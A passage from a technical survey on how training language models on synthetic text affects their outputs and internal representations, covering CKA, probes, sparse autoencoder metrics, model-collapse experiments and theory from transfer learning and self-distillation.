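Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two representations are. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two models' activations on the same texts, with the mean of each column subtracted. The linear version, from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

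where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The formula compares the similarities between texts in one model with the similarities between the same texts in the other. If both models place two leases close together and a recipe far away, the score is high, even if they use entirely different directions to do it. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations has no effect, and the two models can have different widths.

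A low similarity score shows that two representations differ, but not which is better. A model's representations would change if it learned a great deal about law, just as they would if it were damaged. Some difference is normal after any change of data. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on different image datasets had similar early layers but dissimilar later ones. A comparison over time therefore needs a matched control trained on real data.

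Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the similarity score expected by chance rises with the ratio of dimensions to texts, so a small sample can produce a high score. For random activations with 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 texts, the expected score is about 0.5. Comparing every pair of layers and reporting the best match inflates the score further. To correct for both effects, they shuffle the order of the texts in one model many times, repeat the whole calculation each time, and count only similarity above what shuffling produces. After this correction, most of the CKA evidence that vision and language models converge as they get larger disappeared, though the models' nearest neighbours for each item still overlapped.

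A debiased form of CKA also fixes the problem, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026). *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the chance score depends on the effective dimension of the activations rather than the width of the layer. So if training on synthetic text changes this effective dimension, the part of the model's raw CKA score that is due to chance will change too.

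### Probes on all units and probes on a few

Probes test whether a representation contains information about a particular concept. A full probe uses every activation at a layer, or every latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), while a few-unit probe uses only the few most informative about the concept. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* compares probes on one, two and five SAE latents with probes on all of them.

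Suppose a full probe recognises legal text 95% of the time both before and after a model trains on synthetic data, but the accuracy of a probe on the single best latent falls from 90% to 65%. The information is still there, but it has spread over more latents, so the concept has lost sparse localization. If the full probe's accuracy had also fallen to 65%, the model would have lost the information or stopped encoding it in a form that a linear classifier can use.

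A full probe has thousands of inputs and can easily fit accidental patterns in a small labelled set, so it needs testing on texts outside that set, ideally from a different source.

Probes that use only a few SAE latents can fail merely because the SAE split a concept in one model and not in the other. Training several SAEs on each model, with identical settings, shows how much of a difference between the models comes from this splitting. A full probe on the raw activations is another useful check, because a probe on latents can't find information that the SAE failed to capture.

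Some evidence from images suggests that probes predict the usefulness of synthetic data much better than rank does. Desai and Narendra (2026), in *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction*, trained image classifiers on real negative examples and synthetic positive ones, using five datasets, and embedded the images with three pretrained models. The accuracy of a linear probe on the embeddings correlated at 0.99 or 1.00 with the performance of the best classifier, while the effective rank of the differences between real and synthetic images correlated at −0.31 to 0.02. Five datasets are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. Both measures also describe the data through a fixed model, so the study doesn't show how training on the images changed any model's features.

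### SAE reconstruction and automated explanations

Researchers judge an SAE partly by its reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the real activations and the SAE's version of them. Because an SAE can lower this error simply by using more latents, they also report its sparsity, usually as the number of latents active per token.

An old SAE may have higher reconstruction error on a newly trained model because the activations have moved away from the directions in its dictionary, even if the model's features are no worse. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* therefore also fine-tunes the SAE on each new model. If this closes the gap in error between the synthetic-data model and its control, the old dictionary was out of date; if the gap remains, the new activations are harder for the SAE to reconstruct. Even if the gap closes completely, individual latents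 may be less useful than before, because different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations equally well.

Automated interpretability scores are meant to measure whether people could understand the latents. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes an explanation. A language model then uses that explanation to try to tell correctly marked passages from incorrectly marked ones.

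*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to models with random weights, which cannot predict text. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. In many settings, the random copies got similar explanation scores and reconstruction results to the trained models. Trained and random models differed more at the smallest sizes, but at 6.9 billion parameters their explanation results overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise.

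Heap and colleagues suggest one possible explanation: text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most passages, and a random network largely preserves this sparsity. They measure the complexity of each latent by the entropy of its activity over tokens, a rough indicator of how abstract it is. Latents from random models were active on just one or a few distinct tokens, and did not become more complex in later layers as those from trained models did.

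The same weakness could hide the effects of narrow data. If a model trained on template contracts replaced its general legal feature with a few detectors for single words, its interpretability score could stay the same or even improve.

### Estimating superposition

SAEs can also provide an estimate of superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives shares $p_i$. The number of effective features $F$ and the superposition ratio $\psi$ are then

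$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer. A layer with 500 neurons and 1,000 effective features has a ratio of 2. Effective rank could never show this, because it cannot exceed the width of the layer. In toy models, where researchers know the true features, the estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the real amount of superposition.

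Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers them. The estimate should also be lower on narrow text, because a set of contracts activates fewer SAE latents than a library of varied books.

A lower ratio can accompany better generalization. Bereska and colleagues found that superposition in small networks fell sharply during grokking, when a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly starts to solve new ones. Training image classifiers to resist adversarial inputs increased or reduced the number of effective features, depending on task difficulty and network size. So it takes another test to tell whether a change in superposition after training on synthetic data is harmful.

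### Deleting a feature

A probe may rely on a latent that only correlates with the concept. Causal tests check for this by setting selected latents to zero and measuring what changes. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* uses two such tests from SAEBench, a public suite of sparse autoencoder (SAE) tests.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Suppose a classifier learns to detect legal texts from data in which those texts are all formal and the others are all chatty, so it partly learns to detect formality. Researchers delete the latents most associated with formality and test the classifier on texts where the two properties are unrelated. If accuracy improves, those latents isolated formality well enough to remove it without removing the legal content. In targeted probe perturbation, researchers delete the latents for one concept and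 check whether only that concept's probe gets worse.

Both tests measure the effect on a classifier attached to the model, so they show how cleanly the latents separate concepts but not whether the model itself uses them. Testing that requires running the later layers on the altered activations and checking whether the predictions change, for example whether "hereinafter" becomes less likely. A null result is ambiguous, because the model may encode the same information in another latent. Deleting many latents at once can also produce activations unlike any the model normally has, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the concept.

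### Retraining only the last layer

A transfer test freezes the body of the network, replaces its last layer, and trains only the new layer on a new task. This is the same procedure as fitting a full probe to the final activations, except that the task should be one the original training did not target. Garrido and colleagues, for example, took networks trained on general photographs and tested them on satellite images, car models, and plant and animal species.

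Freezing the body matters because retraining the whole network could repair or replace poor features. Measurements that take less compute are not a good substitute for running the test. When Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Python code, neither pretraining loss nor effective rank reliably predicted the results, although they did not freeze the network in this experiment.

A poor transfer result may have a harmless cause, since the final layer of a language model specialises in predicting the next token and a middle layer may hold more general features. Testing several layers guards against mistaking this specialisation for a worse representation. The number of labelled examples can also affect which model performs better. In the theory of Njaradi and colleagues, the best number of dimensions depends on how much labelled data is available, so a compressed representation could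 perform better than a less compressed one with 100 examples and worse with 100,000.

### Matching the tests to the two senses of "degrade"

Transfer tests and full probes on unfamiliar human text measure how general a representation is. Measuring interpretability requires probes that use only a few latents, causal tests, and explanations that a person has checked for more than single-word triggers. Effective rank, intrinsic dimension and CKA can show that a representation has changed, but they can't establish on their own that it has become less general or less interpretable.

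The tests are most informative in combination. The table assumes that the comparison is with a matched real-data control, on the same broad set of held-out human texts:

| Result for the model trained on synthetic data | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Transfer tests and full probes are worse | Its features are less general |
| Full probes are equal, but few-latent probes and causal tests are worse even with a refitted SAE | Its features are less interpretable but about as general |
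| The old SAE does worse, but a refitted one matches the control on every test | Its features have moved, and old monitoring tools need refitting |
| Explanation scores are equal, but latents are active on fewer distinct tokens | Its features may be simpler, so transfer tests are needed |
| Only effective rank or CKA differs | Its features are different, with no sign that they are worse |

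## What repeated training on model output does to text and performance

In the best-known experiments on synthetic data, researchers train a chain of models, each on text written by the one before, and record how the text and the models' predictions change. Almost all of the evidence concerns data and outputs rather than the models' internal representations. Diversity usually falls during these experiments, but the researchers don't control it.

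### The original result

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), and a paper in *Nature* the following year brought it wide attention. In what they call early collapse, a model loses information about the tail, the items that are each rare but together make up a large share of a distribution. In late collapse, it merges different parts of the distribution until its output barely resembles the original.

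*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 2023 language experiment in which Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small open model, on Wikipedia text, and then fine-tuned each later generation on its predecessor's output. Perplexity on human text rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. The later models mostly wrote text to which the first model also assigns high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. The later models were clearly worse, but the decline was much milder than "collapse" suggests.

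The same work traces the damage to three kinds of error. A finite sample misses some rare items by chance. A model of limited capacity cannot represent the true distribution exactly, however much data it gets. Imperfect training may not find the best model that this capacity allows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes these errors as building up over generations.

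Xie and Hu add that the method of generating text matters, since a low temperature removes rare items before the next model sees the data. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, follow the 2023 generation method, which uses beam search to look for the most likely continuation instead of drawing one at random. Some of the lost variety in such experiments must therefore come from the generation method rather than from what the models failed to learn.

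### How sampling removes rare items

Suppose that an item, such as a word or a type of contract clause, makes up 1 in 1,000 of the items in a corpus. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 items misses it completely is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Suppose the next model learns exactly the frequencies in its sample and generates the next 1,000 items from them. An item missing from the sample has a frequency of zero, so under replacement, where each model trains only on its predecessor's output, it can never return. The rare items that survive become more common on average, so rare items as a group keep their share of the corpus, but the number of distinct rare items shrinks.

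Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, work out how fast average diversity falls in this process. If $D_m$ is the expected chance that two random draws from generation $m$ differ, and each generation has $n$ samples, then

$$D_m = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^m D_0$$

With 1,000 samples, diversity by this measure falls by 0.1% per generation and takes about 693 generations to halve. Eventually only one item is left, and each item's chance of being that one equals its original frequency.

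Rare items disappear much sooner than that. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that an item that occurs $c$ times in the original sample survives $k$ generations with a probability of about $1 - e^{-c\,g_k}$, where $g_k$ is between $1/k$ and $3/k$. For samples of 1,000, this gives:

| Occurrences in the original sample | Chance of surviving 10 generations | Chance of surviving 100 generations |
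|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 86% |

Average diversity falls by only about 1% over the first 10 generations and 10% over 100. A researcher who tracked only this average would hardly notice the loss of most of the rarest items, but a count of distinct items would show it immediately.

The same formula implies that sampling acts slowly in a large corpus. An item that occurs 10,000 times has a better than even chance of lasting 10,000 generations. Experiments with real language models show damage within ten generations, so sampling alone probably doesn't explain the damage.

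A language model learns which token follows each context, and most contexts are rare, so it may see only a handful of examples of a given context even in a huge corpus. Seddik and colleagues point out that collapse within a single context could then be quick. But a neural network also shares what it learns between similar contexts and never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a token that is missing from one generation can return in a later one.

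To test their theory on transformers, Seddik and colleagues trained a small one on Shakespeare and treated its output distribution as the true distribution. They then trained a chain of models with the same architecture, so that limited capacity would matter less. The models' predictions drifted further from the first generation's when the training text was all synthetic, and stayed stable when it included original text.

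### Replacing the data or keeping it

What happens to the old data largely determines whether errors build up without limit. The simplest case is estimating an average. In an example from *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025), each generation draws $n$ numbers from a bell curve centred on the previous estimate and takes their mean as the new estimate. Each round adds $1/n$ to the expected squared error, so this error is ten times as large after ten rounds as after one.

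Larger synthetic datasets slow this down. If the dataset doubles every generation, the error never exceeds $2/n$. Xu and colleagues prove that the dataset must grow faster than linearly to keep the error bounded for unbiased estimators, and faster still for biased ones. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves related results for almost every individual run, whereas earlier proofs covered the average across runs.

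Accumulation also limits the error, and more cheaply. If each generation adds $n$ synthetic items to everything that came before, the batch added in generation $i$ is only $1/i$ of the data. Its random error moves the estimate by $1/i$ as much, which adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's:

| Data in generation $i$ | Error added in generation $i$ | Total after 10 generations | Eventual limit |
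|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ new synthetic items | $1$ | 10 | None |
| $i \times n$ new synthetic items | $1/i$ | 2.9 | None |
| The original data and all synthetic data so far | $1/i^2$ | 1.55 | $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.645$ |

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved the last of these bounds for linear regression and ran the matching experiment on language models. They pretrained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In each generation, they sampled a dataset of the same size from the latest model, either replaced the old data with it or added it to the old data, and trained a new model from scratch. Prediction error on held-out stories rose for every model size and both sampling temperatures when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated it.

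Accumulation also gives later models more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control with growing datasets that were entirely synthetic. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, which is consistent with the middle row of the table. The benefit of keeping the original stories therefore did not come only from having more data.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" data in this experiment, TinyStories, using a kindergarten vocabulary. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether accumulation preserves rare content in human text. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried accumulation on image models trained on faces, the later models still lost details such as glasses.

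*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the bound to a wide family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression. The bound holds even though the original data shrinks to $1/G$ of the total by generation $G$. But the proof assumes large samples and a model of the correct form, so that all errors are random. A language model also makes systematic errors, such as overusing certain phrases, and averaging over more of its output doesn't remove them. Even where the bound applies, it allows an error up to 64.5% larger than if the model were trained only on the original data.

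### Small shares of synthetic data

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), which focuses on systematic errors, seems to contradict the results on accumulation. It proves that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

An example shows how both can be true. Suppose that 2% of real contracts contain an arbitration clause, but only 1% of synthetic ones do. A model trained on a mix with 10% synthetic contracts will settle on a frequency of 1.9%. Adding more of the same mix won't raise this to 2%, though adding only real data would close the gap. The scaling law, which relates performance to dataset size, therefore flattens out earlier for the mix than for real data.

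"Collapse" here means this lasting gap, which can be very small if the synthetic share is small or the synthetic data is accurate. It can occur without repeated generations. The gap does not arise in the accumulation proofs because their synthetic data differs from real data only by chance.

*Strong Model Collapse* also finds that larger models degrade more once the synthetic data differs enough from the real data. A plausible reason is that larger models also fit the errors in the data more closely.

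*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* tested these predictions at a larger scale, in a single round of pretraining. Earlier work had reported collapse in a 124-million-parameter model with as little as 1% synthetic data. In the larger study, the effect depended on the kind of synthetic text. Rephrased web pages mostly helped, but textbook-style text often hurt even when most of the mix was natural, and led to notably higher loss on other kinds of text, especially when the training budget was small.

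This is roughly what we would expect from the arbitration example, since a model that writes a textbook from scratch can skew the content as well as the wording. Less diverse content could partly explain the worse results. But textbook-style text also differs from web text in style and difficulty, and the loss measures the models' outputs, so the comparison doesn't show that low diversity harmed their features.

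### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three are based on loss on real data, and require it to rise sharply, to rise at all, or to rise without limit. One is a change in the scaling law. The other four describe changes in the distribution of the model's output, in which the variance shrinks to zero, categories vanish or merge, the tail disappears, or the model starts producing things the real distribution does not contain.

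Researchers can disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the original OPT-125M result is not collapse if the term means loss that rises without limit, merged categories or a vanished tail, but that it is collapse under the last definition. The result also counts as collapse if any rise in loss is enough, because the loss settled above the first model's.

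Average loss and diversity can move in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues consider a chain of models that repeatedly estimate the variance of a bell curve from samples of fixed size. As the chain gets longer, the probability that the estimate is close to zero approaches 100%. Yet the average estimate stays correct and its expected squared error grows without limit, because the estimate becomes enormous in a tiny share of runs. The average therefore shows little about how diversity changes in a typical run.

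Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming predictions depend on developers deleting all their old data every generation, which doesn't happen in practice. They take the loss of rare material much more seriously. That loss is also more relevant to internal features, since a model can't easily learn a feature for something absent from its training data.

### How much human text is enough

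Developers could add some human text to each generation's training data, and theorists have tried to calculate how much is needed. Seddik and colleagues studied a mix of original data and output from the latest model. In their simulations, adding more synthetic data moved the distribution further from that of the first model but left average diversity about the same, so a corpus can change without becoming less varied. Their theorem guarantees that the change stays small only when the amount of synthetic data is tiny relative to the original data.

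Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, study a dataset that gains new human data and new synthetic data at every step. Earlier work measured a model's error by the straight-line distance between its probabilities and the true ones, which is nearly useless when there are many possible outcomes. If one distribution is spread evenly over half of 10,000 words and another over the other half, their straight-line distance is only 0.02, even though they have no words in common. Marchi and colleagues instead use the Fisher-Rao distance, which takes its maximum value for such a pair regardless of the number of words.

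Using this stricter measure, they conclude that stability takes more human data than earlier results implied. The required ratio of human to synthetic data depends heavily on how frequent the rarest item is. If its frequency is 1 in 1,000 and the sampling temperature is 1, the theorem requires over two million human items for every synthetic one.

No developer comes close to that ratio, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary. In the same example, under the equation that Marchi and colleagues start from, a perfectly trained model would return to the human distribution with any steady supply of human data, however small. The theorem is good evidence that rare items are the hardest to protect, but it provides very little evidence about whether a mix of half human and half synthetic text is safe.

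### Several models learning from each other

In practice, a model's synthetic data may come from several other models, each with its own sources. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network, with an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it. The paper defines collapse as an error much larger than training on the same amount of natural data would give.

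In their account, a model that trains only on its own output collapses. So does a model that trains on human text and that collapsing model's output, because the errors carry over. But a model trained only on synthetic text can avoid collapse as long as its teacher learned from human data and does not draw on a collapsing source. The results cover linear regression and a broad class of statistical estimators. Collapse here means that errors grow without limit, so a model that avoids it may still have lost some of the tail of the distribution.

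Hodel and West tested whether using more models slows the decline. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small pretrained model and fine-tuned each copy on its share. The copies then generated new text, which Hodel and West pooled, shuffled and redistributed for the next round. They repeated this ten times and measured perplexity on human text.

A single model did best at first because it had the most data. Its perplexity then rose quickly, while the group of 16 models started out worse and improved. The group of four did best on average over all ten rounds. When the models had 350 million parameters instead of 125 million, the group of 16 did best after ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the synthetic text with real text in each round helped the single model most but hardly changed the best group size.

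Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text like its own, but that the same text may be informative for a model trained on different data. This fits Schaffelder and Gatt's finding that a model predicted human text better after fine-tuning on answers from four models than on answers from one.

Hodel and West varied diversity by changing the number of models, not the variety of the text. Each model in a larger group also trained on less data per round, which would itself limit the damage if the data was harmful. After further tests, they concluded that the amount of data can't fully explain the result. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from more varied training text, and it measured only the models' predictions, not their internal representations.

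### Which parts of language change first

Counts of rare items don't distinguish technical terms from grammatical constructions. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, used an idea from the study of human languages to ask which kinds of language disappear. A language passed through a chain of learners tends to become more regular, because regular patterns are easier to learn. If nobody needs to communicate with it, it can also become too simple to express much.

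Guo and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B through ten generations under replacement. In each generation, the latest model generated 50,000 passages, and they fine-tuned the original base model on those passages. Because every generation starts from the same base model, any decline over the generations comes through the text and not through repeated changes to one model's weights.

Rare constructions disappeared first. In LLaMA-2's English output, the rarest quarter of the tracked constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, measured by entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on the conversation or the speaker's purpose, such as rhetorical questions, lasted about four generations on average, compared with almost nine for basic sentence patterns.

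Verbs became more regular. The share of regular forms in a set of test verbs rose from 0.62 to 0.87 in English and from 0.48 to 0.70 in German, and the equivalent measure for Turkish rose from 0.71 to 0.91. "Wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" mostly remained through all ten generations.

The most unusual result concerns compositionality, which Guo and colleagues tested only in English. Their score is the correlation between how similar two sentences are in meaning and how similar they are in grammatical form. They also gave the models COGS, a test of handling new combinations of familiar words and structures. Both scores rose for three generations and then fell well below where they started:

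| Generation | Compositionality, all text kept | COGS accuracy, all text kept | Compositionality, best 70% kept | COGS accuracy, best 70% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

In the runs shown in the last two columns, a larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions about it, whether it was consistent, and whether it could be summarised faithfully. Keeping a random 70% of passages, instead of filtering by these scores, made no significant difference, and compositionality ended at 0.33. Both filters discarded the same amount of text, so the difference between their results must come from which passages they kept.

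This choice affected both diversity and quality, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either. Guo and colleagues report that the quality filter better preserved the distribution of word frequencies. They measured this with the Zipf exponent, which describes how steeply frequency drops from common to rare words. The exponent fell from 1.07 to 0.82 without a filter, but only to 0.97 with the quality filter. They interpret a fall as narrowing, but for a fixed vocabulary a lower exponent means that words are used more evenly, so the fall alone is weak evidence of narrowing.

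Compositionality may rise early on because the first few generations remove irregularities from human text. To rule this out, Guo and colleagues started another run from artificial text with completely regular grammar. Compositionality still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling much more clearly to 0.33. The base model had also already learned from ordinary human text, which could have reintroduced irregularity.

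### Lost outputs and lost features

The mathematical results can't show whether a network's features get worse, because the models they analyse don't learn features. Seddik and colleagues' model has a separate set of probabilities for every context, so nothing it learns about one context carries over to another. Dey and Donoho's models fit weights to inputs chosen in advance. A network must also learn which properties of a passage to encode, and it might keep encoding a property long after it stops producing text with that property.

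If the tenth-generation model in Guo and colleagues' study hardly ever writes rhetorical questions, it may have lost the feature that distinguishes them from ordinary questions, or it may have kept the feature and learned to give those sentences a lower probability. The second explanation is quite likely because 50,000 short passages contain something like 10 million tokens, while LLaMA-2's pretraining used 2 trillion. A full probe could help distinguish the two explanations if researchers ran it on the same human-written questions in the first and tenth generations and in a matched real-data control.

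The fall in COGS accuracy is harder to explain as a change in how the model writes, because COGS tests how a model handles sentences it is given. But it doesn't show which ability got worse. Guo and colleagues put five worked examples in each prompt, and a model fine-tuned on rambling synthetic passages might get worse at following such examples without getting worse at processing sentence structure. The effective rank they report stayed almost constant while compositionality rose, but it measures the range of meanings in the generated sentences, not the models' activations.

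## Mathematical reasons why narrow data could limit learned features

Theories of transfer learning, self-distillation and superposition might explain how narrow training data could change a model's features. Researchers developed these theories mostly to answer other questions, so applying them to synthetic text requires extra assumptions.

### Features that no training task uses

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) studies models that learn several tasks through one shared representation. A function $h$ turns each input into $r$ features, and each task $j$ has its own function $f_j$ that makes predictions from those features. The model learns $h$ from $n$ examples of each of $t$ training tasks. It then keeps $h$ fixed and learns a new task from $m$ examples, much like a transfer test in which researchers retrain only the last layer.

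Leaving out constants and logarithms, their theorem limits the extra error on the new task to about

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(h) + t\,C(f)}{nt}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(f)}{m}}$$

where $C(h)$ and $C(f)$ measure how complex the shared and task-specific functions can be, and $\nu$ is the diversity of the training tasks. The definition of $\nu$ compares two errors: if a flawed representation adds an average error of $e$ on the training tasks, it adds at most about $e/\nu$ on the hardest new task. When $\nu$ is small, a representation can do very well in training and badly elsewhere.

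In the linear case, each task's prediction depends on a weighted sum of the features. These weights form a matrix $A$ with one row per task. Up to a constant, $\nu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $A^\top A/t$. This eigenvalue measures how heavily the tasks use the direction they use least.

Suppose that the true representation of a passage has two features, how legal its language is and how formal it is. If every training task depends only on the legal feature, every row of $A$ is $(1, 0)$ and

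$$\frac{A^\top A}{t} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If no training task depends on formality, the smallest eigenvalue is 0. A representation that replaces formality with random noise then fits every training task equally well, so no amount of data on those tasks can identify the formality feature. If one task in 100 depends only on formality, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01, and the first term of the bound is 50 times as large as with an even split.

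An upper bound like this can be too pessimistic. Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, work out how fast the best possible method learns the shared directions in linear regression and some classification problems. If inputs have $d$ dimensions and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue from the linear case, the error in the learned directions is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda n t}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda^2 n^2 t}}$$

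The product $\lambda n t$ is roughly the number of examples that use the rarest direction. If only one task uses it, $\lambda$ is $1/t$ and the first term is $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is about what that task's data alone would allow. The older upper bound, $\sqrt{dt/n}$, becomes useless as the number of tasks approaches the number of examples per task.

This makes replacing human text with synthetic text look riskier than adding synthetic text to it. If replacement cuts the share of tasks that use a feature from 1% to 0.1%, the first term grows by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If the synthetic text is added instead, $\lambda$ falls but $t$ rises, and the first term stays the same. The second term grows, but it only matters once there are so many narrow tasks, with so few examples each, that their noise obscures the rare direction.

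*Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (Xu and Tewari, 2021) shows that one task with many outputs can be equivalent to many tasks. Next-token prediction is one task with an output for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own weights in the final layer, and these could play the role of the rows of $A$. If so, narrower wording is unlikely to remove a feature completely. For example, formality affects the probability of thousands of tokens, so a rewriting model could eliminate "hereinafter" and "aforesaid" and still leave many other tokens that depend on formality.

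The theorem doesn't cover training text that is all equally formal. It assumes that new tasks have the same distribution of inputs as the training tasks, so it doesn't apply to new tasks where formality varies. According to *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026), a model can't learn a shared direction that no training task uses, and its features are unconstrained where there are no training inputs. Less varied synthetic text could cause either problem. Researchers can study the first separately by varying the tasks while keeping the objects the same, as *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) does.

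The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the true features exactly and that training finds the best solution. The guarantee is much weaker if the task-specific functions are flexible, because a flexible function can make up for a flawed representation. Good training performance is then weak evidence that the representation is right. Xu and Tewari prove that when each $f_j$ is a small nonlinear network, the number of tasks needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, so 20 features could take on the order of a million tasks. In a language model, the final layer feeds a linear map, but a middle layer feeds many nonlinear ones. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the middle layers, which may hold the more general features.

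### Refitting a model to its own predictions

In self-distillation, a model's predictions become the training labels for the next model of the same kind. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses this for regression with a penalty on complicated functions. Each model trains on the same inputs, and only the labels change.

Any set of labels for those inputs is a sum of fixed patterns, and each pattern has a strength $d_k$ that depends on how easily the model can fit it. With a typical penalty, smooth trends are strong patterns and jagged details are weak ones. If $c_t$ is the penalty in round $t$, fitting the model multiplies the size of pattern $k$ by

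$$\frac{d_k}{d_k + c_t}$$

The next round applies another such factor to what is left. With a fixed penalty of 0.1, this share of each pattern would remain:

| Rounds of fitting | Pattern of strength 1 | Pattern of strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 50% |
| 2 | 83% | 25% |
| 5 | 62% | 3% |
| 10 | 39% | 0.1% |

In the paper, the penalty changes every round so that every model has the same error on its training labels. As the predictions shrink, it takes a larger penalty to produce that error. After a finite number of rounds, the predictions become zero everywhere. Until then, weak patterns shrink faster than strong ones, as in the table.

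Mild shrinkage can help. Label noise affects all the patterns, while most of the signal is usually in the strong ones, so the first rounds may remove more noise than signal. Mobahi and colleagues illustrate this with 11 noisy points from a sine curve. The fit improved at first, then became too smooth, and collapsed after four rounds. When they repeatedly distilled image classifiers, test accuracy also rose before it fell, while accuracy on the original training labels dropped.

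*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that repeated self-distillation never raises the expected error if each round uses the best mix of the previous model's predictions and the labels that model was trained on. This is partly true by construction, because the best mix can always give the predictions zero weight.

*Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) shows that, for data with a few strong directions above a uniform background, a model can reach the best possible rescaling of its patterns with one round of self-distillation per strong direction. In general, fewer rounds aren't enough. All but one of the fits need a negative penalty, which can enlarge a pattern instead of shrinking it. Using the same penalty every time does worse. So the damage in the table comes from repeating the same shrinkage, and a developer could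 avoid it by tuning the penalty in each round.

The theory also does not closely match training on synthetic text, because a language model that writes its own training data changes the inputs as well as the labels, and it samples tokens instead of passing on exact predictions. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) analyses the effect of sampling below a temperature of 1. Suppose a model has two states and stays in the current one with probability 0.8. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the odds of staying from 4:1 to 16:1, and then to 256:1 if the next model learns those odds exactly and is sampled at the same temperature. The second eigenvalue of the transition matrix rises from 0.6 to 0.88 and then 0.99. Variety is lost here as eigenvalues grow towards 1, whereas in self-distillation the weak components shrink towards zero.

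In Mobahi and colleagues' model, the patterns stay fixed and only their contribution to the predictions changes. The theory can therefore explain why a rare distinction stops affecting a model's predictions, but it doesn't show that the model stops encoding that distinction.

### Limited room for features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, study which features a network keeps when it doesn't have a dimension for each. They trained small networks to compress $n$ features $x$ into $m$ numbers and then recover them:

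$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each feature is usually absent. The loss is the squared error in recovering the features, weighted by each feature's importance. Storing another feature lowers the error on that feature but can interfere with the others. Features stored in opposite directions interfere very little, because ReLU sets the negative values they cause to zero.

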